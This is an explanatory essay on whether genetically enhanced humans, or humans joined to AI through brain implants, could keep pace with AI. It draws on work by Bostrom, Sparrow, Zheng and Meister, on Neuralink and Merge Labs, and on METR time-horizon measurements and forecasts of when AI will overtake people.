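Genetic enhancement might create a barrier to reproduction between enhanced and unenhanced people as a side effect. An engineer who wanted to add many genes at once might put them on an extra pair of chromosomes, to avoid disturbing the existing 23 pairs. A child with one enhanced and one unenhanced parent would then have one extra chromosome without a partner, which could interfere with making eggs or sperm. This would probably reduce the child's fertility rather than eliminate it, since some people born with a small extra chromosome have children.

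To become a separate species, enhanced people would have to be able to breed with one another but not with everyone else. If every clinic used its own design, people enhanced at different clinics might also be unable to breed with each other. Kornienko expects parents to want different things, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, and Bostrom expects a continuum of modified people that overlaps with the unmodified. National Geographic's *Fear of a Eugenicist Planet* adds that a new species needs a population large enough to survive inbreeding and bad luck.

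The philosopher Oderberg argues in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* (2014) that a superhuman species with a body is impossible even in principle. He classifies organisms by their appearance, structure and characteristic function rather than by their genes or ancestry. Even if his argument works, it would not help the people Hawking was worried about, because people can become unimportant to members of their own species.

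### Could one class pull ahead anyway?

A small advantage could grow if the same families bought it repeatedly. Suppose they chose among ten embryos in every generation and each time gained the 7 IQ points that Nucleus claims for its score. If they married only one another, their descendants would be about 35 points ahead after five generations, or somewhat less as selection used up the useful genetic variation. The average descendant would then score higher than about 99% of other people. But an enhanced person who married an unenhanced one without paying for selection again would pass on only half of the gain on average, and the grandchildren would keep a quarter if the children did the same. A lasting gap of this size would therefore require about 140 years of repeated selection and marriage within the group.

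Prices would probably fall a long way in that time. Kornienko expects genome editing to go from a luxury to common use, as most technologies do, and points out that many European health systems already pay for expensive treatments. But lower prices might not close the gap if rich parents always bought the newest version while everyone else got the previous one. Kornienko also argues that societies already have large inequalities in health, such as a gap of about 12 years in life expectancy between the richest and poorest one per cent of Americans. This is a good reason not to treat gene editing as unique, but the life expectancy gap has persisted in a rich country with modern medicine, so it gives little reason to be confident that a gap in enhancement would close.

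Governments might instead ban enhancement. *Germline engineering and human rights* explains that a European convention allows changes to the human genome only if they are not meant to alter the genome of any descendants. The convention's explanatory notes warn that misuse could endanger "the species itself". The biologist Matthew Willmann told Live Science that such laws would be very hard to evade without the world noticing. He also doubts that a secret programme could learn what to edit. Plant scientists find out what genes do by first making many damaged plants, which he says they can do because plants don't suffer as people would.

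The case of He Jiankui, who went ahead and edited embryos and was caught, supports both Hawking and Willmann. But a few such cases would not create a ruling class, and a programme large enough to do so would be much harder to hide. The law does less to prevent embryo selection than embryo editing, because American companies can already openly sell intelligence scores for embryos.

On whether enhanced people would turn on everyone else, Bostrom replies to Annas and colleagues that every society contains groups that could band together and exterminate the rest. For example, the tallest 90% of people could kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but this is prevented by laws and institutions that don't depend on everyone having equal abilities. Kornienko similarly points out that mathematicians and professional basketball players have extraordinary abilities but have not formed supremacist movements.

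These comparisons are only partly reassuring. Tall people do not inherit titles, marry only tall people or live apart from the short. A hereditary aristocracy is a closer match for Silver's GenRich, and aristocracies have often written laws to suit themselves. People can also treat others as a lower kind of human without any biological basis, as Kornienko acknowledges in discussing racism. The danger that Annas and colleagues describe could therefore arise without a real species boundary, but only if the enhanced saw themselves as a group and had enough power to capture the institutions that Bostrom relies on. Scattered, modestly enhanced children with unenhanced cousins would not form such a group.

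On human rights, Bostrom replies that Western societies have extended full moral status to more and more people, including women, non-white people and men without property, without taking it from those who already had it, and could extend it to posthumans too. This shows that unenhanced people need not lose their rights, but in each of those cases a powerful group was granting status to a less powerful one. Unenhanced people would have to rely on the more powerful group not to exclude them.

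### Yesterday's child

Silver and Hawking assume that the enhanced would stay on top. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, argues that if the technology kept improving, they would be overtaken as well. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet enhance people by editing their genes, so the subject deserves urgent debate only if the technology will improve quickly.
2. If it does, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still.
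3. Effective genetic enhancement has to happen in the embryo, so people cannot update their enhancements later.
4. Sooner or later, every enhanced person will have genes that parents no longer choose, because better ones are available.

Sparrow calls such people obsolete, by which he means more than that their genes are worse than someone else's. A thing becomes obsolete when progress towards some goal produces a better version of it, so calling people obsolete treats them as products. He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who worried that genetic enhancement would blur the line between what is born and what is made.

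Sparrow expects practical harm too. Employers would want young adults for a few years and then prefer the next cohort. Parents who had paid for the best genes available would see other people's children get better ones, and their own children might notice their parents' disappointment. People who wanted children would never find the right time to conceive, because waiting would always mean a better enhancement. Unenhanced people would become obsolete as well, even if only a few parents used the technology.

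If Sparrow is right, Silver's two classes would be unstable. The enhanced would be ranked by year of birth, and a poor child born in 2060 might have better genes than a billionaire's child born in 2035. Older enhanced people would still have their money, jobs and votes, and they would share an interest with the unenhanced in making sure that what people get doesn't depend on when they were born.

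Sparrow concedes that the social effects are speculative and that slow progress would make obsolescence resemble ordinary ageing. How far earlier cohorts would fall behind depends on the size of the gap. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points within each cohort and the later cohort averages 4 points more, a randomly chosen member of the later cohort would outscore a randomly chosen member of the earlier one about 57% of the time. An employer would then learn much more from an interview than from a date of birth. With a gap of 15 points, the figure would rise to 76%, and with 30 points, to 92%.

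Four points is about the difference between the 2019 estimate for choosing among ten embryos and what Nucleus claimed in 2026. A perfect score of the same kind would add only about 2 more points, so this method would soon level off. Sparrow's reply to the general point about limits is that further enhancement in some respect would probably remain possible for many decades. That is plausible for multiplex editing or iterated embryo selection, but with those methods it would take a long time to find out whether a change had worked, a difficulty Sparrow himself mentions. Parents in 2035 could not know that their child's edits were better than the 2030 edits, because the children of 2030 would be five years old.

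People also don't value one another only by rank. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, but young people did not start to see their grandparents as outdated. Sparrow could answer that nobody designed those gains, and that adults can retrain when their skills go out of date but cannot replace their genes. He also anticipates the objection that people are more than their genes, and replies that individuals would still choose their own ends but humans would have become the type of thing that can go out of date. This is his most philosophical claim and the hardest to test. It seems too strong, because parents can want a healthier or cleverer child without thinking that the child exists for a purpose that a later child would serve better.

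### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Sparrow fears that each cohort of enhanced children will have abilities that earlier cohorts cannot match. AI companies already replace their models this way, improving on each one within months and eventually retiring it. In both cases, the predecessors might lose their influence without anyone attacking them. But a new cohort of people takes about two decades to grow up, which gives voters, courts and parents time to react.

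Enhanced people would also have much more in common with those they surpassed than an AI would. They would need the same air, food and water, and could catch many of the same diseases, so they would have their own reasons to keep the Earth habitable for humans. The first of them would have unenhanced parents, who would teach them to speak and to treat other people decently. They would grow up as citizens, and courts could protect their rights and punish their crimes. An AI has no childhood or family and cannot be imprisoned, though the law can punish its makers. Bostrom treats a being that could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it, as a separate problem. He says its creator would have to ensure that it had "humane inclinations".

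Shared biology and upbringing do not guarantee good treatment. Slaveholders belonged to the same species as the people they enslaved, and enslaved women had nursed many slaveholders as babies.

The comparison is also weaker for people who enhance themselves with machines. Someone born in 2030 cannot exchange their genes for the 2040 version, but a surgeon might be able to replace an outdated brain implant.

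## What could joining brains to computers add to human ability?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, believes that merging with AI is probably the best future available to humans. In his 2017 essay, he argues that two species will conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He would rather have "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being. The alternative he describes is that humans act as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do.

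Altman uses the word "merge" loosely, writing that it could mean plugging electrodes into our brains or becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He thinks the merge has already begun, because phones and social media feeds influence so much of what people do and feel. By that standard almost everybody has merged, but a person and a phone don't act as one agent. The company behind an app often wants its users to keep scrolling when they would rather stop, and Altman admits that he had become addicted to the internet himself.

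Altman's argument also depends on merging to remove the conflict between humans and AI, which a connection alone would not do. Two firms bidding for the same contract would still be rivals even if they could communicate easily. A misaligned AI linked to someone's brain would have another way to influence that person. Engineers would have to align the goals of the person and the AI as well as connect their signals, and Altman does not explain how.

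Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, thinks the main obstacle to combining humans with AI is bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let humans be "symbiotic with AI", and that fingers are too slow for this. If Musk is right, a good enough implant would let people exchange thoughts with a computer far faster than they can type. But a faster connection would add little if the brain itself limits the speed.

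### From electrode to cursor

A surgeon places Neuralink's N1 implant in the skull, and a robot inserts the implant's flexible threads into the brain, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The London hospital trust UCLH says the threads are finer than a human hair and carry over 1,000 electrodes in total. They go into the motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement. In many paralysed people, neurons there still fire when the person tries to move a hand, even though the signal never reaches the muscles.

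Each time a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, which a nearby electrode can pick up. The implant detects these pulses and sends the data wirelessly to a computer. To set up the system, the participant watches a cursor move on a screen and tries to move a hand along with it, while software records which neurons fire for each direction. From these records the software builds a decoder, a formula that turns firing rates into intended movement. A simple one looks like this:

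speed to the right = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

Here r is the current firing rate at an electrode, b is the rate at rest, and w is the weight the software has calculated for that electrode. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest and has a weight of 0.1 centimetres per second. If it speeds up to 30 times a second, it adds 1 centimetre per second of movement to the right, and if it slows to 10, it adds the same amount to the left. A single neuron is unreliable, but errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of neurons. Another set of weights gives the movement up or down.

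The participant sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, as with an unfamiliar mouse. After a few minutes, according to Neuralink's account as summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), participants stop thinking about their hand and the cursor goes where they want. They can write by clicking on letters, but other methods are faster. Some of Neuralink's participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with a letter assigned to each movement. Other research groups have decoded attempts at handwriting, at 90 characters a minute, and attempts at speech, at up to 62 words a minute.

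All of these systems detect attempts to move, including attempts to move the mouth to speak. They don't read thoughts in general. The start-up Aleph, which is developing a rival technology, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. That is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts involve neurons all over the brain.

### Why writing is harder than reading

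Engineers can read from the brain once they find any pattern of activity that reliably goes with what the person is trying to do. A small sample of neurons is enough, and the person can correct mistakes. Writing to the brain is harder because the device has to create a pattern that means something to the person, and current from an electrode tends to excite many nearby neurons, whatever their roles. Nobody knows which neurons would have to fire, and in what order, for someone to suddenly know that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. The pattern probably also differs between people, because everyone learns such facts in their own way.

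Sending signals into the nervous system has worked best where the nerves have a simple layout. Cochlear implants have given useful hearing to hundreds of thousands of deaf people by stimulating points along the inner ear that correspond to different pitches. Sight has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister report that, after decades of work on electrode arrays in the eye, all the recipients were still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Their account is now too bleak, because a newer type of retinal chip has let some people with macular degeneration read letters again. Reproducing an idea in the brain would still be far harder than reproducing an image on the retina.

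Systems that use ultrasound to both read from and write to the brain are only at the proof-of-concept stage, according to a review by Zhang (2026), *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more radical approach. Surgeons would place laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into the tissue and form connections. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would make them fire. This might avoid the damage that wires do to brain tissue, but the patent is not evidence that the method works.

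### How fast can a person think?

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

They start with a skilled typist who copies out 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. A reader who has got as far as "the capital of Fran" learns almost nothing from the next two letters. With five characters to a word, the calculation is:

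2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

Musk would say that the typist's fingers limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor must take in about 65 bits. In one record-breaking solve, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards involves about 226 bits, and the 2018 record of 12.74 seconds gives about 18 bits per second. The competitors hardly used their muscles while memorising, yet they were not much faster than the typist.

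The table compares these rates with those of the senses and implants. The figures for the senses and for ordinary behaviour come from Zheng and Meister. The figures for the mouse and the Neuralink implant are Neuralink's own, as reported by Tesla Mag and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The last row is a claim by the implant company Paradromics in *Think Fast*.

| Channel | Bits per second |
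| --- | --- |
| All sensory input | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Optic nerve of one eye | up to 100,000,000 |
| Human behaviour, overall estimate | about 10 |
| Speech, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Best Neuralink participant | just over 10 |
| Paradromics implant, preclinical | over 200 |

Zheng and Meister put listening to an English presentation at 13 bits per second and speech at 39. The estimates differ mainly because they allow for different amounts of predictability in language. Their overall figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a rough average that could be wrong by a factor of about four. The senses take in about a hundred million times as much, so even an error that large would barely change the comparison.

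To measure cursor control, researchers usually ask the participant to click on a highlighted square in a grid. If the grid has N squares, each correct click counts as log₂(N − 1) bits, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. On a 32-by-32 grid, one correct click per second is about 10 bits per second. Implants are slower for writing. Neuralink's 40 words a minute is about 3 bits per second by the method Zheng and Meister used for the typist.

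Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he had, so he could just as well use a telephone. They call his belief that the mouth and fingers hold our thoughts back the "Musk illusion". We have thoughts one at a time, but because we could have any of a thousand in the next second, it feels as if we were having all of them at once.

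Nobody knows why thinking is so slow. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's thinking. The brain handles sights and sounds in parallel, but when people face two decisions at once, one decision has to wait. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal through the water towards food, and an animal can only go in one direction at a time. This explanation is speculative, but their evidence that the limit lies in the brain rather than the fingers is fairly strong.

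### Objections to the 10-bit limit

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher figure. He is probably right about the nervous system as a whole, and someone controlling a robotic body would need many of those signals. But Musk wants to communicate with an AI, and these signals wouldn't help much with that.

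Paradromics claims that its implant reached over 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed, more than 20 times the first results from Neuralink's implant. The company has an interest in the comparison, and Live in the Future, a technology site, lists the result as preclinical, with no human patients. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how much information the implant can carry, not how much a person could deliberately send. The optic nerve already carries far more than 200 bits per second, but people can't think at that speed.

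In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years. The record had been rising quickly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* gives a best result of 3.7 bits per second for a Stanford University study in 2017. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from the fan site ElonX, reports that Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 in June 2024, on the 133rd day after his surgery. By January 2026, the best published figure was only a little over 10.

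So implants caught up with the mouse and then improved very little, as Zheng and Meister would expect. Arbaugh set his record with only about 15% of his electrodes working, because some of the threads had pulled out of his brain, so a lack of electrodes probably didn't hold him back. But this is weak evidence for a limit on thinking, because the grid test depends on how quickly someone can spot the next square and decide to click on it, and an implant can't speed that up. A better test would be whether people with more advanced implants can write or design things several times faster than able-bodied people, but nobody has reported that they can.

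An implant could also collect information that its user doesn't deliberately send. Researchers have used MRI scans to reconstruct rough versions of the pictures people were looking at. A device might similarly detect confusion or tiredness, so that an AI could explain something again or suggest a break. The 10-bit limit wouldn't apply, because the person would not have to decide what to communicate. But a camera can already record what is in front of someone, and many people would not want a company to have the other information an implant could collect.

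### What screens already do

Computers can already send information to people much faster than people can use it. A page of text on a screen reaches the brain almost at once through the optic nerve but takes a minute or two to read. If an implant sent the same page straight to the visual cortex, the person would still have to read it. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. To learn faster, people would need a device that put knowledge into memory without their perceiving it, and nobody knows how to build one.

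Better AI also makes slow output less of a handicap. Someone can ask an assistant to book the cheapest morning train to Leeds and text their sister the arrival time. The request takes five seconds to say and replaces dozens of clicks. As AI gets better at predicting what people want, they can get the same result by giving it less information.

Zheng and Meister conclude that even most paralysed people could manage without an implant, since they can still speak and could dictate text or give voice commands. This conclusion seems hasty, because people can't dictate a private message in a shared room, and drawing by voice is very awkward. Tesla Mag describes a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day and a woman, paralysed for 20 years, who has started making digital art. People who have also lost their speech have even more to gain.

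A healthy person already has hands and a voice, so the same implant would add much less. It might let a surgeon call up a scan without touching anything, or let someone send a message silently during a meeting. These would be conveniences, roughly like having a better phone. To make people much more capable, an implant would have to improve their thinking or connect them to an AI that did some of it for them. Whether people joined to AI could keep up with AI working alone is a separate question.

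### Devices at the end of 2026

Only about a hundred people had received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). A large share of them received theirs from Neuralink, which implanted its first device in January 2024. The company announced 21 participants two years later and had more than 30 by late November 2026. Its participants have severe paralysis from causes such as spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The first recipient in Britain moved a cursor the day after his operation.

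Neuralink says its implant has caused no serious adverse events. It has improved the implant since Arbaugh's threads came loose, and reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. These are the company's own statements about a small group, most of whom have had the device for less than two years.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, a large final study that companies use to apply for permission to sell a device. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), participants must be American adults with ALS who have a reliable carer and little or no use of their hands, and they should expect to take part for about 24 months. Neuralink has not announced how many people it will recruit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA's review could take another 12 to 18 months, so American patients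 probably won't be able to buy the implant before 2029.

China is ahead in approving implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Its regulator has cleared an implant made by Neuracle, which in July 2026 was the only implanted BCI with such approval, according to 钱 (2026) in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否"弯道超车"*.

Musk said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026. The head of a competing company told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to a few thousand (*Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push*, 2026). Neuralink added roughly ten participants between January and November.

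### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which is trying to build what his essay proposed. The company raised $252 million in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that BCIs will give people a natural way to interact with AI, and that OpenAI will work with Merge on AI models for its research. It lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Like Musk, he therefore has a stake in the idea that people should merge with AI.

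Merge Labs wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue. According to a company post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), it plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information by ultrasound. The company also says that bandwidth and brain coverage must increase "by several orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. It has not said what products it will sell.

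Ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly. When neurons become active, more blood flows to them, and sound waves bouncing off the moving blood cells reveal the change. Zhang gives a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre, but the blood takes 1 to 2 seconds to respond. That delay would make a cursor very hard to steer, so ultrasound may suit slow changes such as mood better than quick commands. It could still carry a lot of information by covering many places at once.

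Focused ultrasound can also change how often neurons fire. To control this more precisely, Merge might use sonogenetics, which means adding genes to chosen cells so that they respond to sound. Merge would then have to persuade healthy people to have genes added to their brain cells. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, says that Merge's technology will take decades to develop.

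Other companies want to avoid surgery. Bridge Neurotech, founded by a former Neuralink engineer, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 for an ultrasound device that people would wear on the head. The main difficulty is that the skull weakens and distorts the signals. In June 2026 Aleph published what it believed was the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made by ultrasound through an intact skull, though the image showed only anatomy and not thoughts.

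Computers can turn thoughts into text without surgery, but only in a limited way. The Conversation's *Can AI read our minds* recounts that in May 2023 American researchers announced they could decode words from brain scans with the help of generative AI. The volunteers had to spend many hours in an MRI scanner while the system learned their brain patterns, and it usually recovered the gist of a sentence rather than the exact words. Researchers at Meta reported in 2025 that they had decoded sentences from the brain's magnetic fields while volunteers typed them. On average, the system got about a third of the characters wrong, and it needed a large scanner in a shielded room, so it was less accurate and much more expensive than a keyboard.

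### Has a device made a healthy person think better?

No company or laboratory appears to have published evidence that an implant makes a healthy person think better. Implant trials enrol patients and usually measure how well they control a device, not how well they reason. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore implants for the "cognitive or physical enhancement" of volunteers once the technology has proved safe.

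The closest result comes from a 2018 study of people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. American researchers recorded the activity of each patient's hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, when the patient remembered something correctly. They then used the electrodes to stimulate the hippocampus with similar patterns, and the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. This is an encouraging sign that stimulating the brain can improve a mental ability. But the study included only a few patients, epilepsy often damages memory, and the same stimulation might not improve memory that already works well.

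Scientists have also tried to improve healthy people's thinking from outside the skull, by passing weak electric currents through the scalp or training people to control their own brainwaves. The gains have been small and inconsistent. Giving healthy volunteers implants would be a much stronger test, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve brain surgery for people who don't need it without good reason to expect a large benefit.

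## Could enhanced or merged humans keep pace with AI?

In September 2001 newspapers reported that Stephen Hawking wanted humans to alter their genes to stay ahead of computers. The Independent's story, based on his interview with the German magazine *Focus*, also mentioned his idea of wiring computers to the brain so that the computers would remain tools. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) welcomed the link to the brain but called genetic engineering of future children "absurdly slow". He wrote that machines would exceed human abilities by the time the first engineered generation grew up.

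Hawking's original words made much the same point. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published them after they had been changed by translation into German and back. Hawking had called genetic improvement slow because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a changed gene, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would double in speed 12 times in 18 years, becoming about 4,000 times faster. He thought it was urgent to connect brains to computers. He gave the same answer to Highfield (2001) in the *Daily Telegraph*, and years later repeated the comparison between genetic improvement and computers in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.

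The two men differed more over how long a link to the brain would help. Kurzweil thought a brain built from DNA had fixed limits, because electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. He expected a brain-machine hybrid to keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, until about mid-century. By then the machine part would have grown so much that the biological part would be "pretty trivial".

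Kurzweil's comparison of speeds exaggerates the gap, since a computer needs many circuit operations to imitate what one neuron does. His expectation that scientists would finish reverse-engineering the brain by about 2031 also looks doubtful, as does his hope of linking it to computers with wireless nanobots, which nobody has built. But AI has improved quickly without either, so his argument about the pace of biology does not depend on them.

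### A childhood compared with AI progress

A child conceived at the end of 2026 would turn 18 in 2045 and might start doing research around 2050, after university. Today's embryo selection would probably add only a few IQ points. Stronger methods would start later. If the first child from a laboratory-made egg were born in 2033, and a programme of iterated embryo selection then took five years, the resulting children would reach adulthood in about 2057.

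To judge what AI might do in the meantime, many forecasters use a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the AI. It then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, which one can write as:

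P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed at one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of several models, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests had too few long tasks.

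Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If that continued, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028, and tasks that take a forty-year career (80,000 hours) in early 2030. At the slower pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would reach career-length tasks in late 2032. It would take until 2050 only if the current trend slowed about sevenfold, to one doubling about every two years. These dates are extrapolated from a trend, and nobody has tested an AI on an 80,000-hour task.

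### What the measurements leave out

An AI with a one-week time horizon could not necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. The human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. For long tasks, they are also partly guesswork. In the January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

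AI does worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

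In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with AI companies' records of their own work. At an 80% success rate, Google's models could handle real research tasks of only about 9 minutes and OpenAI's only about 16 minutes, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tasks. The benchmark trend implied that they could handle tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

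A fixed 41-fold gap would matter little over a childhood, because it amounts to between five and six doublings, or about 19 months at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But a few months is a short record, and staff may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the models, which would hide some of the improvement.

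The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam reports that among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but it too relies on questions that are easy to mark, so it is only partly independent evidence.

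AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its main finding, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate depends heavily on the method, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 and says that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

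Outsiders cannot easily check the explanation for the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

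### When do forecasters expect AI to overtake people?

The METR report led some forecasters to expect superhuman AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, meaning one that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

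These forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Another report could move his forecasts later again.

Other experts expect AGI to take decades. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The experts answered months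 before METR's report on Anthropic.

Under the fast forecasts, AI would overtake the best human researchers before the child conceived in 2026 was born, or while the child was still in nursery school. Under the slow forecast, the child might do useful work for a few years first, or perhaps for a whole career. Keeping pace after that would be much harder, because AI companies could keep releasing better models while the child's children grew up.

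### The slow part of a merged mind

A merged person would not have to wait for a new generation, because the AI part could improve with every new model. But the brain would still work at its own speed. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. For a merged person, his law gives:

speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/k)

Here b is the share of the original working time taken up by work the brain must still do, and k is how many times faster the AI does the rest. Suppose a project takes ten hours, including one hour of decisions that only the person can make. If the AI does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, it needs about five and a half minutes. The project then takes about 65 minutes, which is 9.2 times faster. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the person would still need the hour, so the project could be at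 most ten times faster.

| Share of work at human speed | AI part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

An AI working alone isn't slowed by human thinking. A better implant would save a merged person little time if the person's own thinking took up most of the task. A merged person could approach the AI's speed only by leaving nearly all the work to the AI, which is what Kurzweil meant when he said the biological part would become trivial.

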